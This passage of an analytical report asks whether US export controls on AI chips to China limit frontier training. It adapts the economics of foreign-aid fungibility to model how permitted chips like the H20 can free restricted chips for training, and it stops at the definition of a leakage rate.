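# Fungibility of compute and leakage in targeted AI export controls

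## What the controls restrict and why substitution matters

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most powerful artificial intelligence chips to buyers in China, while still allowing sales of weaker ones. It has changed the cutoff between the two several times. One of officials' stated aims is to limit the training of the most capable AI models. Whether the controls do so depends on whether buyers respond by training less or only by changing which chips they use for which work.

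Suppose a company bought 10,000 chips before they were banned, and uses half to train models and half to serve customers. If it now buys enough permitted chips to serve its customers, it can train on all 10,000 banned chips, twice as many as before, even though the permitted chips do no training. Economists who study foreign aid call this fungibility. A government that receives money for a school it would have built anyway can spend its own money on something else. A company that owned no banned chips would have none to free up, so it would have to train on the permitted chips, however well or badly they did the job. The effect of a ban therefore depends on what the buyer already owns and how well each chip does each job, as well as on which products are banned.

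### Training, inference and the three speeds of a chip

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Running the model mostly means multiplying these weights by other numbers and adding up the results. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that do this in parallel. Their basic operation is the multiply-accumulate, which takes three numbers, A, B and C, and returns A × B + C.

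Training is the search for good weights. The chips run the model on a batch of text, measure how far its predictions were from the real text, work backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust every weight slightly. They repeat this with new batches for weeks or months. Inference is using a trained model to produce outputs. A chatbot, for instance, produces its answer in tokens, each roughly a short word, and for every token the chip has to go through the weights again (or, in many recent designs, a selected part of them).

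Training and inference overlap. Frontier training here means all the computing work that goes into one of the most capable models of its time, including experiments and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a problem, which is inference, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful kind more likely. A chip that is poor at conventional training but good at inference can therefore do part of frontier training directly, without having to free up another chip for it.

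A chip can be good at training and poor at inference, or the reverse, because its performance depends on three speeds, including arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read stored data. Consider a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, running on a single Nvidia H100, the usual standard of comparison. To produce one token for one user, the chip must read 70 gigabytes, which takes about 21 milliseconds at the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic, two operations per weight, takes about 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. Operators eliminate much of this idle time by serving many users at once, because one reading of the weights serves all of them. But each conversation adds its own data to read, and memory often remains the bottleneck. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM),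 stacks of memory placed right beside the processor. In training, thousands of tokens pass through the model for each reading of the weights, so arithmetic speed usually sets the limit.

Training also depends on the links between chips. A frontier model does not fit on one chip, and one chip would need centuries or longer to train it. Thousands of chips work on the same run and have to exchange results at every step, so they sit idle when the links are slow. Engineers can reorganize the work so that less data has to move, but this takes effort and makes training less efficient. A chip with full arithmetic speed and slow links is therefore harder to train on but still quite useful, which mattered a good deal for the first US rule.

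### Two units of measurement

US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). In the definition that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) adopted (the Bureau is the office of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers these export controls),

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Most chips run faster on shorter numbers, so the product comes out about the same at different lengths; where it does not, the highest value counts.

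Nvidia's specification for the server version of the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that speed depends on sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. The Bureau counts only dense operations, which don't use the shortcut and run at half the speed, or 1,979 trillion per second. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The result is the same with 16-bit numbers, because they are twice as long and the chip runs half as fast on them.

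The other unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), is a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of an H100. It is useful for adding up different kinds of chips. A chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800, the threshold that appears repeatedly in the US rules, performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and counts as 0.30 H100e.

Both units measure only arithmetic. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 H100e, although it reads its memory faster than an H100 does. That figure is a reasonable first estimate of the chip's value for training but much too low for inference. Any total in H100e has this weakness, which matters most when judging which chip can take over which job.

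### The rules, 2022 to 2026

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued the first rule, which required a license for chips that both exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored 4,800 or more on a forerunner of TPP. The Bureau would normally refuse the license, but a chip below either threshold could still be sold freely. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Nvidia designed its chips for China to stay under the 600-gigabyte limit. The best known, the H800, kept the H100's 8-bit arithmetic speed but had slower links.

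A year later, in October 2023, the Bureau concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" and dropped the link-speed test. The new rule restricted data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and also those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a high performance density, meaning TPP per square millimeter of chip. Weaker data-center chips and most gaming chips stayed permitted, and exporters of chips that fell in between only had to notify the Bureau in advance. The Bureau added the density test because buyers could otherwise have substituted many small chips for a few large ones. It also extended the licensing requirement to more than 40 other countries, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

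In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, the rule capped chip sales to most of the world, left 18 allied countries almost unrestricted and kept the existing ban on China. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so sales to most of the capped countries stayed as free as before. The episode matters for the third countries through which chips, or the use of them, may reach Chinese companies, but it changed nothing for purchases made inside China.

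The H20 changed status twice in 2025. It had fallen below the October 2023 thresholds, but in April the government imposed a license requirement on it. Nellis and Freifeld of Reuters reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the curb also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips, and that the H20's fast connections had raised concern about its use in supercomputers. Weaker chips remained permitted. In July, NVIDIA announced that the government had assured it of licenses for the H20, as Fortune (2025) reported on July 15. The more powerful H100-class chips remained restricted.

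In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved customers in China. The newer Blackwell chips stayed restricted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on January 15, 2026. It made license applications for chips under a TPP of 21,000 and a memory-bandwidth limit eligible for case-by-case review, subject to conditions that include a cap on volume. Applications for faster chips still faced a presumption of denial. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), Tang and Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology estimate that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, until then the most powerful chip Chinese firms could legally buy.

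The most recent rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that supplies significant compute to companies headquartered in China, but smaller amounts of rented compute are still permitted. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

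Because the rules have changed repeatedly, whether a chip is restricted or permitted depends on the date. An H200 that a Chinese company obtained in the summer of 2025 was restricted, but the same model bought under license a year later is permitted. Since July 2025 the government has loosened the limits on what Chinese companies may buy, but since November 2026 it has tightened the limits on what they may rent.

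### What the controls are for

The official reasons have shifted along with the rules. In 2022 the Bureau wrote mainly about the activities of the Chinese military and state: designing and testing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, making military decisions faster, gathering intelligence, and surveilling citizens without regard for their rights. It mentioned AI models as one means to these ends, but the 2023 rule focused on them. That rule named chips that can "train frontier AI models that have the most significant potential for advanced warfare applications", among them unmanned combat systems and cyberattacks. By January 2026 the Bureau was explaining the controls in terms of relative position, and the H200 rule has conditions meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote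 Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives a narrower reason for the November 2026 rule, which is to stop companies from circumventing the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

A control can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. A weapons laboratory may need a few hundred good chips, so a control that leaks only slightly could fail to stop it while still holding back a company that needs a hundred thousand. Conversely, the government could keep chips from named military users while commercial developers trained whatever they liked. Even for a single aim, the standard of success is unsettled. Tang and Tran find it unresolved whether the controls should cap Chinese capability, slow its advance, or merely shape the conditions under which it develops.

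The aim considered here is limiting frontier training. Substitution matters most for this aim because frontier training needs large amounts of compute, and a developer may not much care where it comes from. This aim is also the easiest to test with numbers. Evidence on whether the controls limit frontier training does not show whether they limit surveillance or missile design.

### Four ways around a restriction

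A buyer who cannot purchase a restricted chip has four main alternatives.

- Permitted chips: the buyer purchases chips that the rules still allow, and either trains on them or gives them other work so that its restricted chips can train.
- Chinese-made chips: Huawei and other Chinese companies supply AI chips of their own, although in December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment that make them harder to produce.
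- Smuggling: intermediaries bring restricted chips into China without a license, often by way of a third country.
- Remote access: the buyer rents restricted chips in a data center abroad and uses them over a network, which US export controls generally did not bar before November 2026, because the Bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity in this way fell outside them, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

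The channels affect one another, so they can't simply be estimated separately and added up. If Chinese companies can buy plenty of H200s, Tang and Tran argue, their demand for rented compute may fall, since owning hardware can be cheaper and exposes them less to policy changes. If the government restricts renting instead, some of the demand may shift to buying hardware, whether legal or smuggled. A chip that arrives through one channel therefore partly replaces compute that would otherwise have come through another, and only the remainder is a net gain to the buyer.

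## How economists study whether earmarked aid is fungible

Economists studying foreign aid have long had to separate net gains from replaced spending, because a donor may be paying for a school that the government would have built anyway. In 1947 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, an economist at the World Bank, said that when the Bank thought it was paying for a power station, it was "really financing a brothel". In the 1950s some member countries wanted loans for health and education, which the Bank did not then offer. The Bank's president told them to pay for those projects with the money that its infrastructure loans had freed.

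Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop (1999), in *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?*, point out that fungibility matters only if donor and recipient want different things, and that even then it may do no harm, since the government may spend the freed money on clinics.

### The model of an earmarked grant

Suppose a government has revenue of 200, buys only schools and arms, and prefers to split its budget evenly, so it spends 100 on each. A donor then gives it 40 for schools. With 240 to spend, the government would choose to spend 120 on each, and the earmark doesn't prevent this. The government spends the donor's 40 on schools, cuts its own school spending from 100 to 80, and moves the other 20 to arms. An auditor would find that the whole grant went to schools, but the outcome is the same as if the donor had given the money without conditions.

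A second government also has revenue of 200 but cares less about schools, so it spends 20 on them and 180 on arms. If it received 40 in cash, it would keep these proportions and spend 24 on schools. An earmarked grant of 40 must all go to schools, so even after the government withdraws all 20 of its own money from them, school spending is 40 rather than 24.

| | Before the grant | After 40 in cash | After 40 for schools |
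|---|---|---|---|
| First government: schools / arms | 100 / 100 | 120 / 120 | 120 / 120 |
| Second government: schools / arms | 20 / 180 | 24 / 216 | 40 / 200 |

School spending rises by 20 in both countries, but the earmark did nothing in the first, where cash would have had the same effect. In the second, cash would have added only 4, so the other 16 are due to the earmark. Economists say that an earmark "binds" when it changes what the recipient does, and it binds only when the grant exceeds what the recipient would have spent on the purpose itself. Strictly, the comparison is with what it would have spent if the grant had been cash, which is a little more than it spent before, because the grant makes it richer. For a government with revenue R that spends a fixed share s of its budget on schools, a grant G binds when

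G > s × (R + G)

The second government reaches this point with a grant of about 22, the first only with a grant of 200.

A donor could go further and require the government to add the grant to whatever it spent before. The first government would then have to spend 140 on schools. Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu (1998), in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, explain why donors find this hard to enforce. Revenue in poor countries swings a lot from year to year, so last year's budget is a bad guide to what the government would have spent this year without the grant. Aid is also very hard to track when several donors don't coordinate, and some of it never passes through the budget. The paper therefore treats fungibility as a matter of degree and uses φ for the share of a grant that the government manages to treat as its own revenue. At φ = 0 the government adds the whole grant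 to its earlier spending, and at φ = 1 it behaves as if the grant were cash.

In the model of Devarajan and colleagues, a government may divert only part of its aid because diverting it brings a penalty, such as less aid the following year. Their formula can be applied to the first government, with a donor who wants its 40 in aid to raise school spending to 140. If there is no penalty for falling short, the government spends 120. If each unit of shortfall reduces later aid by 0.2, it spends 132.5, and once the reduction reaches about 0.29, it spends the full 140. A fairly mild penalty is enough in this example, but the donor has to notice the shortfall to impose it.

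### From the model to a regression

No one can observe the same country in the same year with and without a grant. Researchers instead compare many years, and often many countries, with an equation of roughly this form:

S = a + b × A + c × R + d × Z + error

Here S is government spending on a sector, including aid, A is the aid earmarked for that sector, and R is the money the government has available apart from aid. Z stands for other influences, such as income per person, infant mortality or aid to other sectors. A regression finds the values of a, b, c and d that best fit the data. Many studies also give each country its own constant a, so that the estimates rest on changes within countries rather than lasting differences between them.

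The coefficient b is the one that matters. If b is 1, an extra dollar of school aid goes with an extra dollar of school spending, and the aid is not fungible. If b is 0, school spending does not move, which means that the government has taken out a dollar of its own for every dollar the donor put in. Full fungibility strictly means that b equals c, since a government that treats aid as cash will still spend a little of it on schools. The fungible share in the model of Feyzioglu and colleagues follows from the two coefficients:

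φ = (1 − b) / (1 − c)

In the example above, b is 0.5 for both governments because 40 of aid raised school spending by 20. But c is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so φ is 1 for the first and about 0.56 for the second. In real budgets c tends to be small (0.08 for education and 0.02 for health in their data), so a value of b near 0 indicates almost complete fungibility.

This assumes that the aid appears in the government's accounts, but much of it doesn't, because donors also hire consultants, train nurses or build hospitals themselves. *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (Van de Sijpe, 2013) shows how such off-budget aid changes the interpretation of b. Suppose a donor spends 40 directly on teacher training in a country whose government spends 100 on schools. If the government changes nothing, its accounts still show 100, and b is 0 even though it has diverted nothing. If it cuts its own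 spending by 40, the accounts show 60 and b is −1. So a coefficient of 0 means nearly full fungibility for on-budget aid but no fungibility for off-budget aid. A researcher who combines the two kinds of aid will therefore overestimate fungibility.

Using the recipient's own records of aid avoids that mistake but creates another, because those records omit off-budget aid. If off-budget aid rises and falls with recorded aid and also affects government spending, the estimate for recorded aid will be wrong too, and may be too high or too low.

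### What the main studies found

Howard Pack and Janet Rothenberg Pack studied one country at a time, choosing countries whose governments reported both aid and spending by sector. They estimated the equations for the different kinds of spending jointly, because money spent on one is not available for another. *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (Pack and Pack, 1990) found that Indonesia's government spent aid largely as donors intended, without lowering taxes or diverting money to running costs unrelated to development. McGillivray and Morrissey (2001) tabulated the results of several such studies in *Fiscal Effects of Aid*, where a dollar of aid to Indonesia is associated with $1.37 of extra development spending.

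In the Dominican Republic, by contrast, Pack and Pack (1993), in *Foreign Aid and the Question of Fungibility*, concluded that fungibility had thwarted the donors' intentions. McGillivray and Morrissey's table shows domestic revenue falling by 39 cents and total spending by 27 cents for each dollar of aid, which implies that most of the money went into reducing the deficit. Devarajan and colleagues report that Pack and Pack found aid partly fungible in Sri Lanka. The results differed across all three countries, so a donor to a fourth would not know which to expect.

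Feyzioglu and colleagues tried to get a general answer by pooling data across countries. Their base sample has 128 yearly observations from 14 developing countries between 1971 and 1990. In these countries, an extra dollar of aid was associated with 95 cents of extra government spending, so hardly any of it ended up as lower taxes. When they repeated the estimate with 38 countries, including the original 14, the figure fell to 33 cents.

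This large drop is hard to interpret because the smaller sample includes only countries with complete enough data. Governments that keep good records may also be the ones that donors can supervise, though the paper does not test this. The sector results come only from these 14 countries, where aid didn't look fungible overall. The authors think wider data would probably have strengthened the evidence of fungibility between sectors.

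They had to use low-interest loans to measure aid to each sector, because they could not get figures for grants by sector. The table gives their main estimates, which use central government spending. The standard error measures uncertainty, and the true value will usually lie within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Sector | Extra sector spending per dollar of loans to it (b) | Per dollar of other resources (c) | Fungible share φ | Standard error of φ |
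|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and communication | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Energy | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Agriculture | −0.05 | 0.03 | 1.08 | 0.16 |
| Health | −0.31 | 0.02 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| Education | 1.55 | 0.08 | −0.60 | 1.58 |

Almost all the money lent for transport and communication stayed in that sector. Loans for agriculture did not raise agricultural spending, and loans for energy fell in between. The paper found no evidence that aid ended up in military budgets. Its estimates for education and health are so imprecise that they are consistent with any fungible share from 0 to 1. It still counts education among the fungible sectors, based on another estimate that treats all sectors jointly and uses data on public investment. That estimate puts education's fungible share, φ, at 1.57, while the same method with central government spending puts it at −2.99. McGillivray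 and Morrissey reasonably ask how a fungible share can be negative or greater than one. The transport result deserves the most confidence because it is much the same under every method. The agriculture and energy results are less reliable, and the education result is too unreliable to use.

Devarajan and colleagues applied a similar method to 18 African countries from 1971 to 1995. An extra dollar of aid was associated with 89 cents of extra government spending, split almost equally between investment, running costs and repaying old loans. Few donors probably intended their aid to repay old loans, but a country that stopped repaying risked losing all access to foreign money. Education spending rose by nearly the full amount of education aid once they excluded Botswana, an outlier. Spending on transport and communication rose by 36 cents for each dollar of aid to that sector, compared with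 13 cents for each dollar of the government's other resources, so the earmark had some effect, but not much. Aid to agriculture, health and industry did not detectably raise spending in those sectors.

Such findings change how a donor should judge its own projects. Devarajan and Swaroop (1998) argue in *The implications of foreign aid fungibility for development assistance* that the usual ways of evaluating aid's effectiveness are not really accurate if the aid paid for something that would have happened anyway. For example, a school may be excellent, but if it would have been built without the aid, its quality doesn't show what the donor's money achieved.

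Van de Sijpe studied education and health again, with more countries (108, from 1990 to 2003) and with data on grants as well as loans. Like earlier researchers, he first used total aid to each sector. The coefficient b was 0.004 for education and 0.26 for health, which on the usual reading means that aid was almost fully fungible in education and mostly fungible in health. He then separated on-budget aid from off-budget aid. He used sector program aid, which donors transfer to the government, as a proxy for the first, and technical cooperation, meaning the experts, training and scholarships that donors mostly pay for directly, as a proxy for the second.

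For program aid, the coefficient b was 1.21 in education and 0.84 in health, close to 1, which indicates no fungibility. For technical cooperation, b was within 0.01 of zero in both sectors, which also indicates no fungibility because this aid is off-budget. Technical cooperation makes up more than 70% of education aid and about 40% of health aid, so it had lowered the combined coefficients.

If off-budget aid has twice the variance of on-budget aid, the two vary independently, and both are equally fungible, then two thirds of the weight in the combined estimate falls on off-budget aid. Its coefficient is exactly 1 lower than that of on-budget aid, so the combined estimate is 0.67 too low. Correcting for this raises the education estimate from 0.004 to 0.67 and the health estimate from 0.26 to 0.93.

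Van de Sijpe's finding on technical cooperation is more solid than his finding on program aid. The first survived nearly every change he made to the method, while the second rests on small amounts of aid in rather few countries. Leaving out Tonga alone raises the education coefficient for program aid from 1.21 to 1.51, and the coefficient turned negative when he compared changes from one year to the next. He draws a firm conclusion only for technical cooperation. Even that conclusion was disputed for health, where Lu and colleagues had earlier found that aid displaced governments' own spending. *The fungibility of health aid* (2013), a reply to a related critique by Van de Sijpe, accepts the distinction between the two kinds of aid as valid, but it defends the earlier data as good enough for on-budget aid and calls his empirical conclusions overstated.

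### The flypaper effect

In the simple model, recipients move money freely to wherever they want it, but in practice this often seems not to happen. Economists first noticed this inside the United States. An unconditional federal grant to a state makes its residents better off by that amount, just as if their incomes had risen, and the state could pass most of the money on to them by cutting taxes. On this reasoning, Hines and Thaler (1995) write in *The Flypaper Effect*, a dollar of grants should raise state spending by 5 to 10 cents. Many studies have found a much larger rise, in some cases close to the full dollar. The economist Arthur Okun called this the flypaper effect because money sticks where it hits. Hines and Thaler also discuss studies that find similar behavior in firms.

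Inman (2008), in another paper called *The Flypaper Effect*, reviews the explanations. Some supposedly unconditional grants may have been matching grants, which pay the state in proportion to what it spends and so make spending cheaper. Researchers may have left out a factor that drives both grants and spending. Voters may also not notice the grants, or may misunderstand how they affect the budget. Inman finds none of these explanations sufficient and thinks politics is the most promising one, since elected officials have their own reasons to spend a grant instead of returning it to taxpayers.

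Two papers by Vegh and Vuletin explain the flypaper effect without assuming that anyone makes a mistake. *Unsticking the Flypaper Effect Using Distortionary Taxation* starts from the fact that taxes do damage beyond the money they take, because people change their behavior to avoid them. A dollar of tax-funded public spending therefore costs residents more than a dollar. A grant doesn't carry that extra cost, so it makes sense to spend more of it publicly. *Unsticking the Flypaper Effect in an Uncertain World* looks instead at how much a province saves for bad times. Grants that don't rise and fall with local incomes provide some insurance, so the province can save less. Data from Argentine provinces for 1963 to 2006 fit this explanation well.

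The flypaper effect seems to exist in foreign aid too. In *The Flypaper Sticks Even When Aid Travels Overseas*, Marshall, Saunoris and Woodbury (2021) find that a dollar of aid raises the recipient's public spending by more than a gain in income alone would explain. Their lowest estimate is 21 cents.

The flypaper evidence doesn't prove that earmarks hold, because most of it concerns how money is divided between the government and its taxpayers. A government can keep a grant instead of cutting taxes and still move the money from schools to arms. The cost of taxes and the ignorance of voters give it no reason to leave school money in schools, but confusion among officials might keep the money there. McGillivray and Morrissey describe "aid illusion," in which the ministers who set the budget mean to divert a grant, but the officials who carry out the budget misjudge the grant's size or conditions,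 so school spending rises anyway. They add that the same confusion can also unintentionally cut spending on the donor's purpose.

### How far to trust the estimates

No one can observe what a government would have spent without the grant. The regression estimates this from other years and other countries, which works only if aid does not respond to what governments are doing, and it probably often does. Suppose a government has already decided to raise school spending from 100 to 140, and a donor who likes the plan gives 40 toward it. Spending and aid both rise by 40, so the regression gives a coefficient of 1, although the aid did not change spending. Now suppose a bad harvest would have forced the government to cut school spending from 100 to 60, and the donor makes up the difference. Spending stays at 100, so the regression gives a coefficient of 0, although the aid prevented a cut of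 40. Controlling for R and Z corrects for the plan or the harvest only to the extent that these variables capture it.

Researchers have tried to account for the possibility that aid responds to government spending. Feyzioglu and colleagues measured aid by what donors had paid out, which mostly reflects earlier decisions, and used the previous year's values for several control variables. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a donor can commit money to a plan years ahead. Van de Sijpe found signs of such a response in his own data. If aid did not respond to spending, comparing each year with the country's average should give similar results to comparing it with the year before, but for program aid the results were very different. When he used a method that allows for the response, the estimates for program aid became too imprecise to support a conclusion, while those for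 technical cooperation still suggested little displacement.

Misclassified aid is a separate problem. McGillivray and Morrissey note that none of the fungibility studies they review measured very precisely how much aid donors had intended for each kind of spending, which is needed to test whether recipients respected those intentions. Feyzioglu and colleagues had data only on loans, which were a rather small part of aid in many of the poorer countries. If the loans come with grants for the same sector, the coefficient on loans includes the effect of both and is too high. Donors' records also include money that never left the donor country.

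McGillivray and Morrissey also criticize fungibility studies more broadly for mostly looking at one year at a time and treating taxes and borrowing as a side issue. Donors are slow to pay out aid and ministries are slow to spend it, so a weak link between aid and spending in the same year may only reflect delay. The two economists see little reason to worry about diversion in any single year if spending on the things donors favor rises over several years. This argument is fair, but crediting aid with a slow rise in school spending would still require an estimate of what spending would have been without the aid.

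### When earmarks hold

Earmarked aid is most dependably spent as intended when the recipient spends little of its own money on the same purpose. Van de Sijpe gives the example of a government that spends $100 million on health and receives $200 million worth of health services directly from a donor. The government can move only its own $100 million elsewhere. This limit is important because the relevant category of spending is often narrow. A government may spend a great deal on education but almost nothing on the foreign experts and training courses that donors provide. If it can't use those experts in place of the teachers it already pays, it has little to cut in response. Van de Sijpe suggests this as one reason why technical cooperation displaces so little government spending. He also suggests that governments may fail to offset donors' direct spending because they don't know how large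 it is.

The form of the aid can also make it less fungible. Feyzioglu and colleagues offer two possible reasons for their result on transport. Lenders in this sector often require the government to pay a significant part of the project's cost, which keeps the government's own money in the sector. Roads and ports are also built in large units, so a government can't easily make small cuts to its spending on them. Feyzioglu and colleagues proposed these explanations after finding the result, and they call the reason uncertain.

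Supervision is the one condition that researchers have tested with some success. Devarajan and colleagues could not observe how closely donors watched each government, so they used the number of donors instead, reasoning that each donor finds it harder to monitor a government that has many. In transport and communication and in education, less of the aid stayed in its sector as the number of donors rose. They found no such link in the other four sectors, but aid had not raised spending in three of those.

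## Applying the aid model to restricted and permitted chips

When the United States lets a Chinese company buy an H20 but not an H100, it resembles a donor who pays for a school. The H20's slow arithmetic works like an earmark, because it makes the chip a poor choice for training regardless of the buyer's intentions. But the buyer still decides how to use its other chips. The model below is this report's own adaptation of the earmarked grant to this case.

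### A model with two kinds of chip

Suppose a developer holds R restricted chips and can buy P permitted ones. Serving its users would take D restricted chips, and it must meet this inference load before it trains anything. One permitted chip does the training work of α restricted chips and the inference work of β, where β is larger than α.

Since permitted chips are comparatively better at inference, the developer gives them that work first. They cover βP of the load. The restricted chips cover the other D − βP and train with whatever remains. As long as βP is at most D, training compute, counted in restricted chips, is

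T = R − (D − βP) = R − D + βP

It takes D/β permitted chips to cover the whole load. Beyond that number all R restricted chips are already training, so any further permitted chips have to train as well:

T = R + α(P − D/β)

Each permitted chip therefore adds β to training compute up to this point, and only α after it. (If the two kinds of chip together can't meet the load, the developer trains on nothing.)

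Now take R = 100, D = 50, α = 0.15 and β = 1.2. These values of α and β roughly describe an H20 relative to an H100, since the H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic speed and about 20% more memory bandwidth. Without permitted chips, the developer trains on 50 restricted chips. If it buys 30 permitted chips, they take over inference that occupied 36 restricted ones, and training compute rises to 86. If it had put the 30 chips directly into training, they would have added only 4.5. Displacement, in which a permitted chip takes over work and frees a restricted one to train, therefore adds eight times as much training compute in this example.

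A developer with the same load but no restricted chips gets far less from the same purchases.

| Permitted chips bought | Training compute with 100 restricted chips | Training compute with no restricted chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 (serves no users) |
| 30 | 86 | 0 (serves 72% of its load) |
| 60 | 102.75 | 2.75 |

In the bottom right cell, about 42 of the 60 chips serve users and the other 18 or so do the training work of 2.75 restricted chips. Displacement is possible only if there are restricted chips to free up, just as a government can divert a grant only by withdrawing its own money.

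A common defense of H20 sales is that the controls exist to disrupt frontier development, which the H20 doesn't enable by itself. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht presents this as what he thinks is the best argument for the sales, without necessarily endorsing it. In the aid model, this argument holds for a developer with no restricted chips, but Chinese companies did have a stock of them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they legally bought A100s, A800s and H800s equivalent to about 217,000 H100s before the government restricted each type of chip.

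The stock of older chips also limits how many H20s could have replaced them. ChinaTalk puts H20 purchases up to April 2025 at nearly 1.5 million. With β at 1.2, fewer than 300,000 H20s would have been enough to take over everything the older chips might have been doing for users. Most of the H20s must have done something else, such as serving additional users, freeing smuggled or rented chips, or training models.

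The model's most doubtful assumption is that D stays fixed. A company that gets more chips may serve more users, just as a government with a school grant spends part of the gain on schools. If half of the new inference capacity goes to new users, the 30 permitted chips free only 18 restricted ones, and training compute reaches 68 instead of 86.

Some of D also comes from training rather than users, because part of reinforcement learning is inference. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Peking University and the Chinese AI developer StepFun, describes a system that can generate the model's attempts on H20s and adjust its weights on H800s, which is displacement within a single training job. The paper reports up to a third more output for the money from mixing chips across data centers in this way.

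The inference stage can be the larger one. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks using 32 H800s in *RollArt*, a paper from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Generation took 54% of the time in each step and adjusting the weights took 23%. Most of the rest went to setting up the environments in which the model worked.

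### Why 1.2 is an upper value for inference

Setting β at 1.2 means assuming that only memory bandwidth matters. That is roughly true of decode, the phase in which a model produces its answer token by token. But in prefill, the earlier phase in which the chip processes the whole prompt, arithmetic speed usually limits performance.

*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) calculates that an H20 can perform about 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and an H100 about 590. These two numbers are enough to estimate β for any workload. If a job needs fewer than 74 operations per byte, memory is the bottleneck on both chips, and an H20 is worth 1.2 H100s. If it needs more than 590, arithmetic is the bottleneck on both, and an H20 is worth 0.15 H100s. In between, β is about 88 divided by the number of operations per byte, so a job that needs 200 has a β of 0.44. On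 this account, α and β are the two ends of one curve, and real inference workloads fall at different points along it.

Where a service falls on the curve depends a lot on how many requests it handles at once. Liu puts decode for a large DeepSeek-style model, with 64 requests shared among 16 H20s, at about 11 operations per byte, well within the favorable end. Commercial services often run many more requests per chip. The Chinese payments company Ant Group runs DeepSeek-R1 on H20s with up to 48 requests on each chip. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), written by Ant engineers, reports that arithmetic becomes the bottleneck in large batches, and that with 64 or 128 requests per chip the H20 is too slow to meet the company's response-speed targets.

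Gao and colleagues also ran the same tasks on six H20s and on two H800s, which together cost about as much as the six H20s. The H800 matches the H100 in arithmetic and memory speed. One task was a visual game with many turns, in which the model has to process a growing history repeatedly. The H800s finished it in as little as 53% of the time the H20s took. The other task was mathematics, with few turns and long answers, and the H20s took 49% to 79% of the H800s' time. Per chip, an H20 did as little as 18% of an H800's work on the game and 42% to 68% of it on mathematics.

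I would not lean on the exact values.

The test used one small model, the times include waiting for the game or math tools to respond, and six chips rarely deliver six times the output of one. Still, all the values are well below 1.2, which considerably changes the result in the example with 100 restricted chips and a load of 50.

| β | Training compute after buying 30 permitted chips | Permitted chips needed to free every restricted chip |
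|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 86 | 42 |
| 0.68 | 70 | 74 |
| 0.42 | 63 | 119 |
| 0.18 | 55 | 278 |

At 0.18, displacement is hardly better than training on the permitted chips directly, which gives 54.5.

A developer can partly avoid this by choosing which inference work to hand over. Gao and colleagues' system sends tasks with long answers to H20s and tasks with long histories to H800s. So the first permitted chips can take the work that suits them best, and later ones have to take work that suits them less. In practice β probably declines gradually as P grows, whereas the model has a sudden drop from β to α.

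The H20 compares most favorably when it handles a single request at a time. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens per second from a version of the H20 with extra memory, against 383.7 from Nvidia's much newer B300. The B300 has about 45 times the peak arithmetic speed at the precisions used, but only 1.67 times the memory bandwidth. But few commercial services can afford to handle one request at a time, so this comparison is a poor guide to the cost of serving millions of users.

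### The leakage rate

The model gives the effect of letting a developer buy permitted chips. To judge a ban, one also has to know how much of the denied compute the buyer makes up in other ways. The leakage rate measures this: it is the extra compute gained through other channels because of a restriction, divided by the compute the restriction denied. If X is the compute denied and L the leakage rate, then

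net restriction = X × (1 − L)

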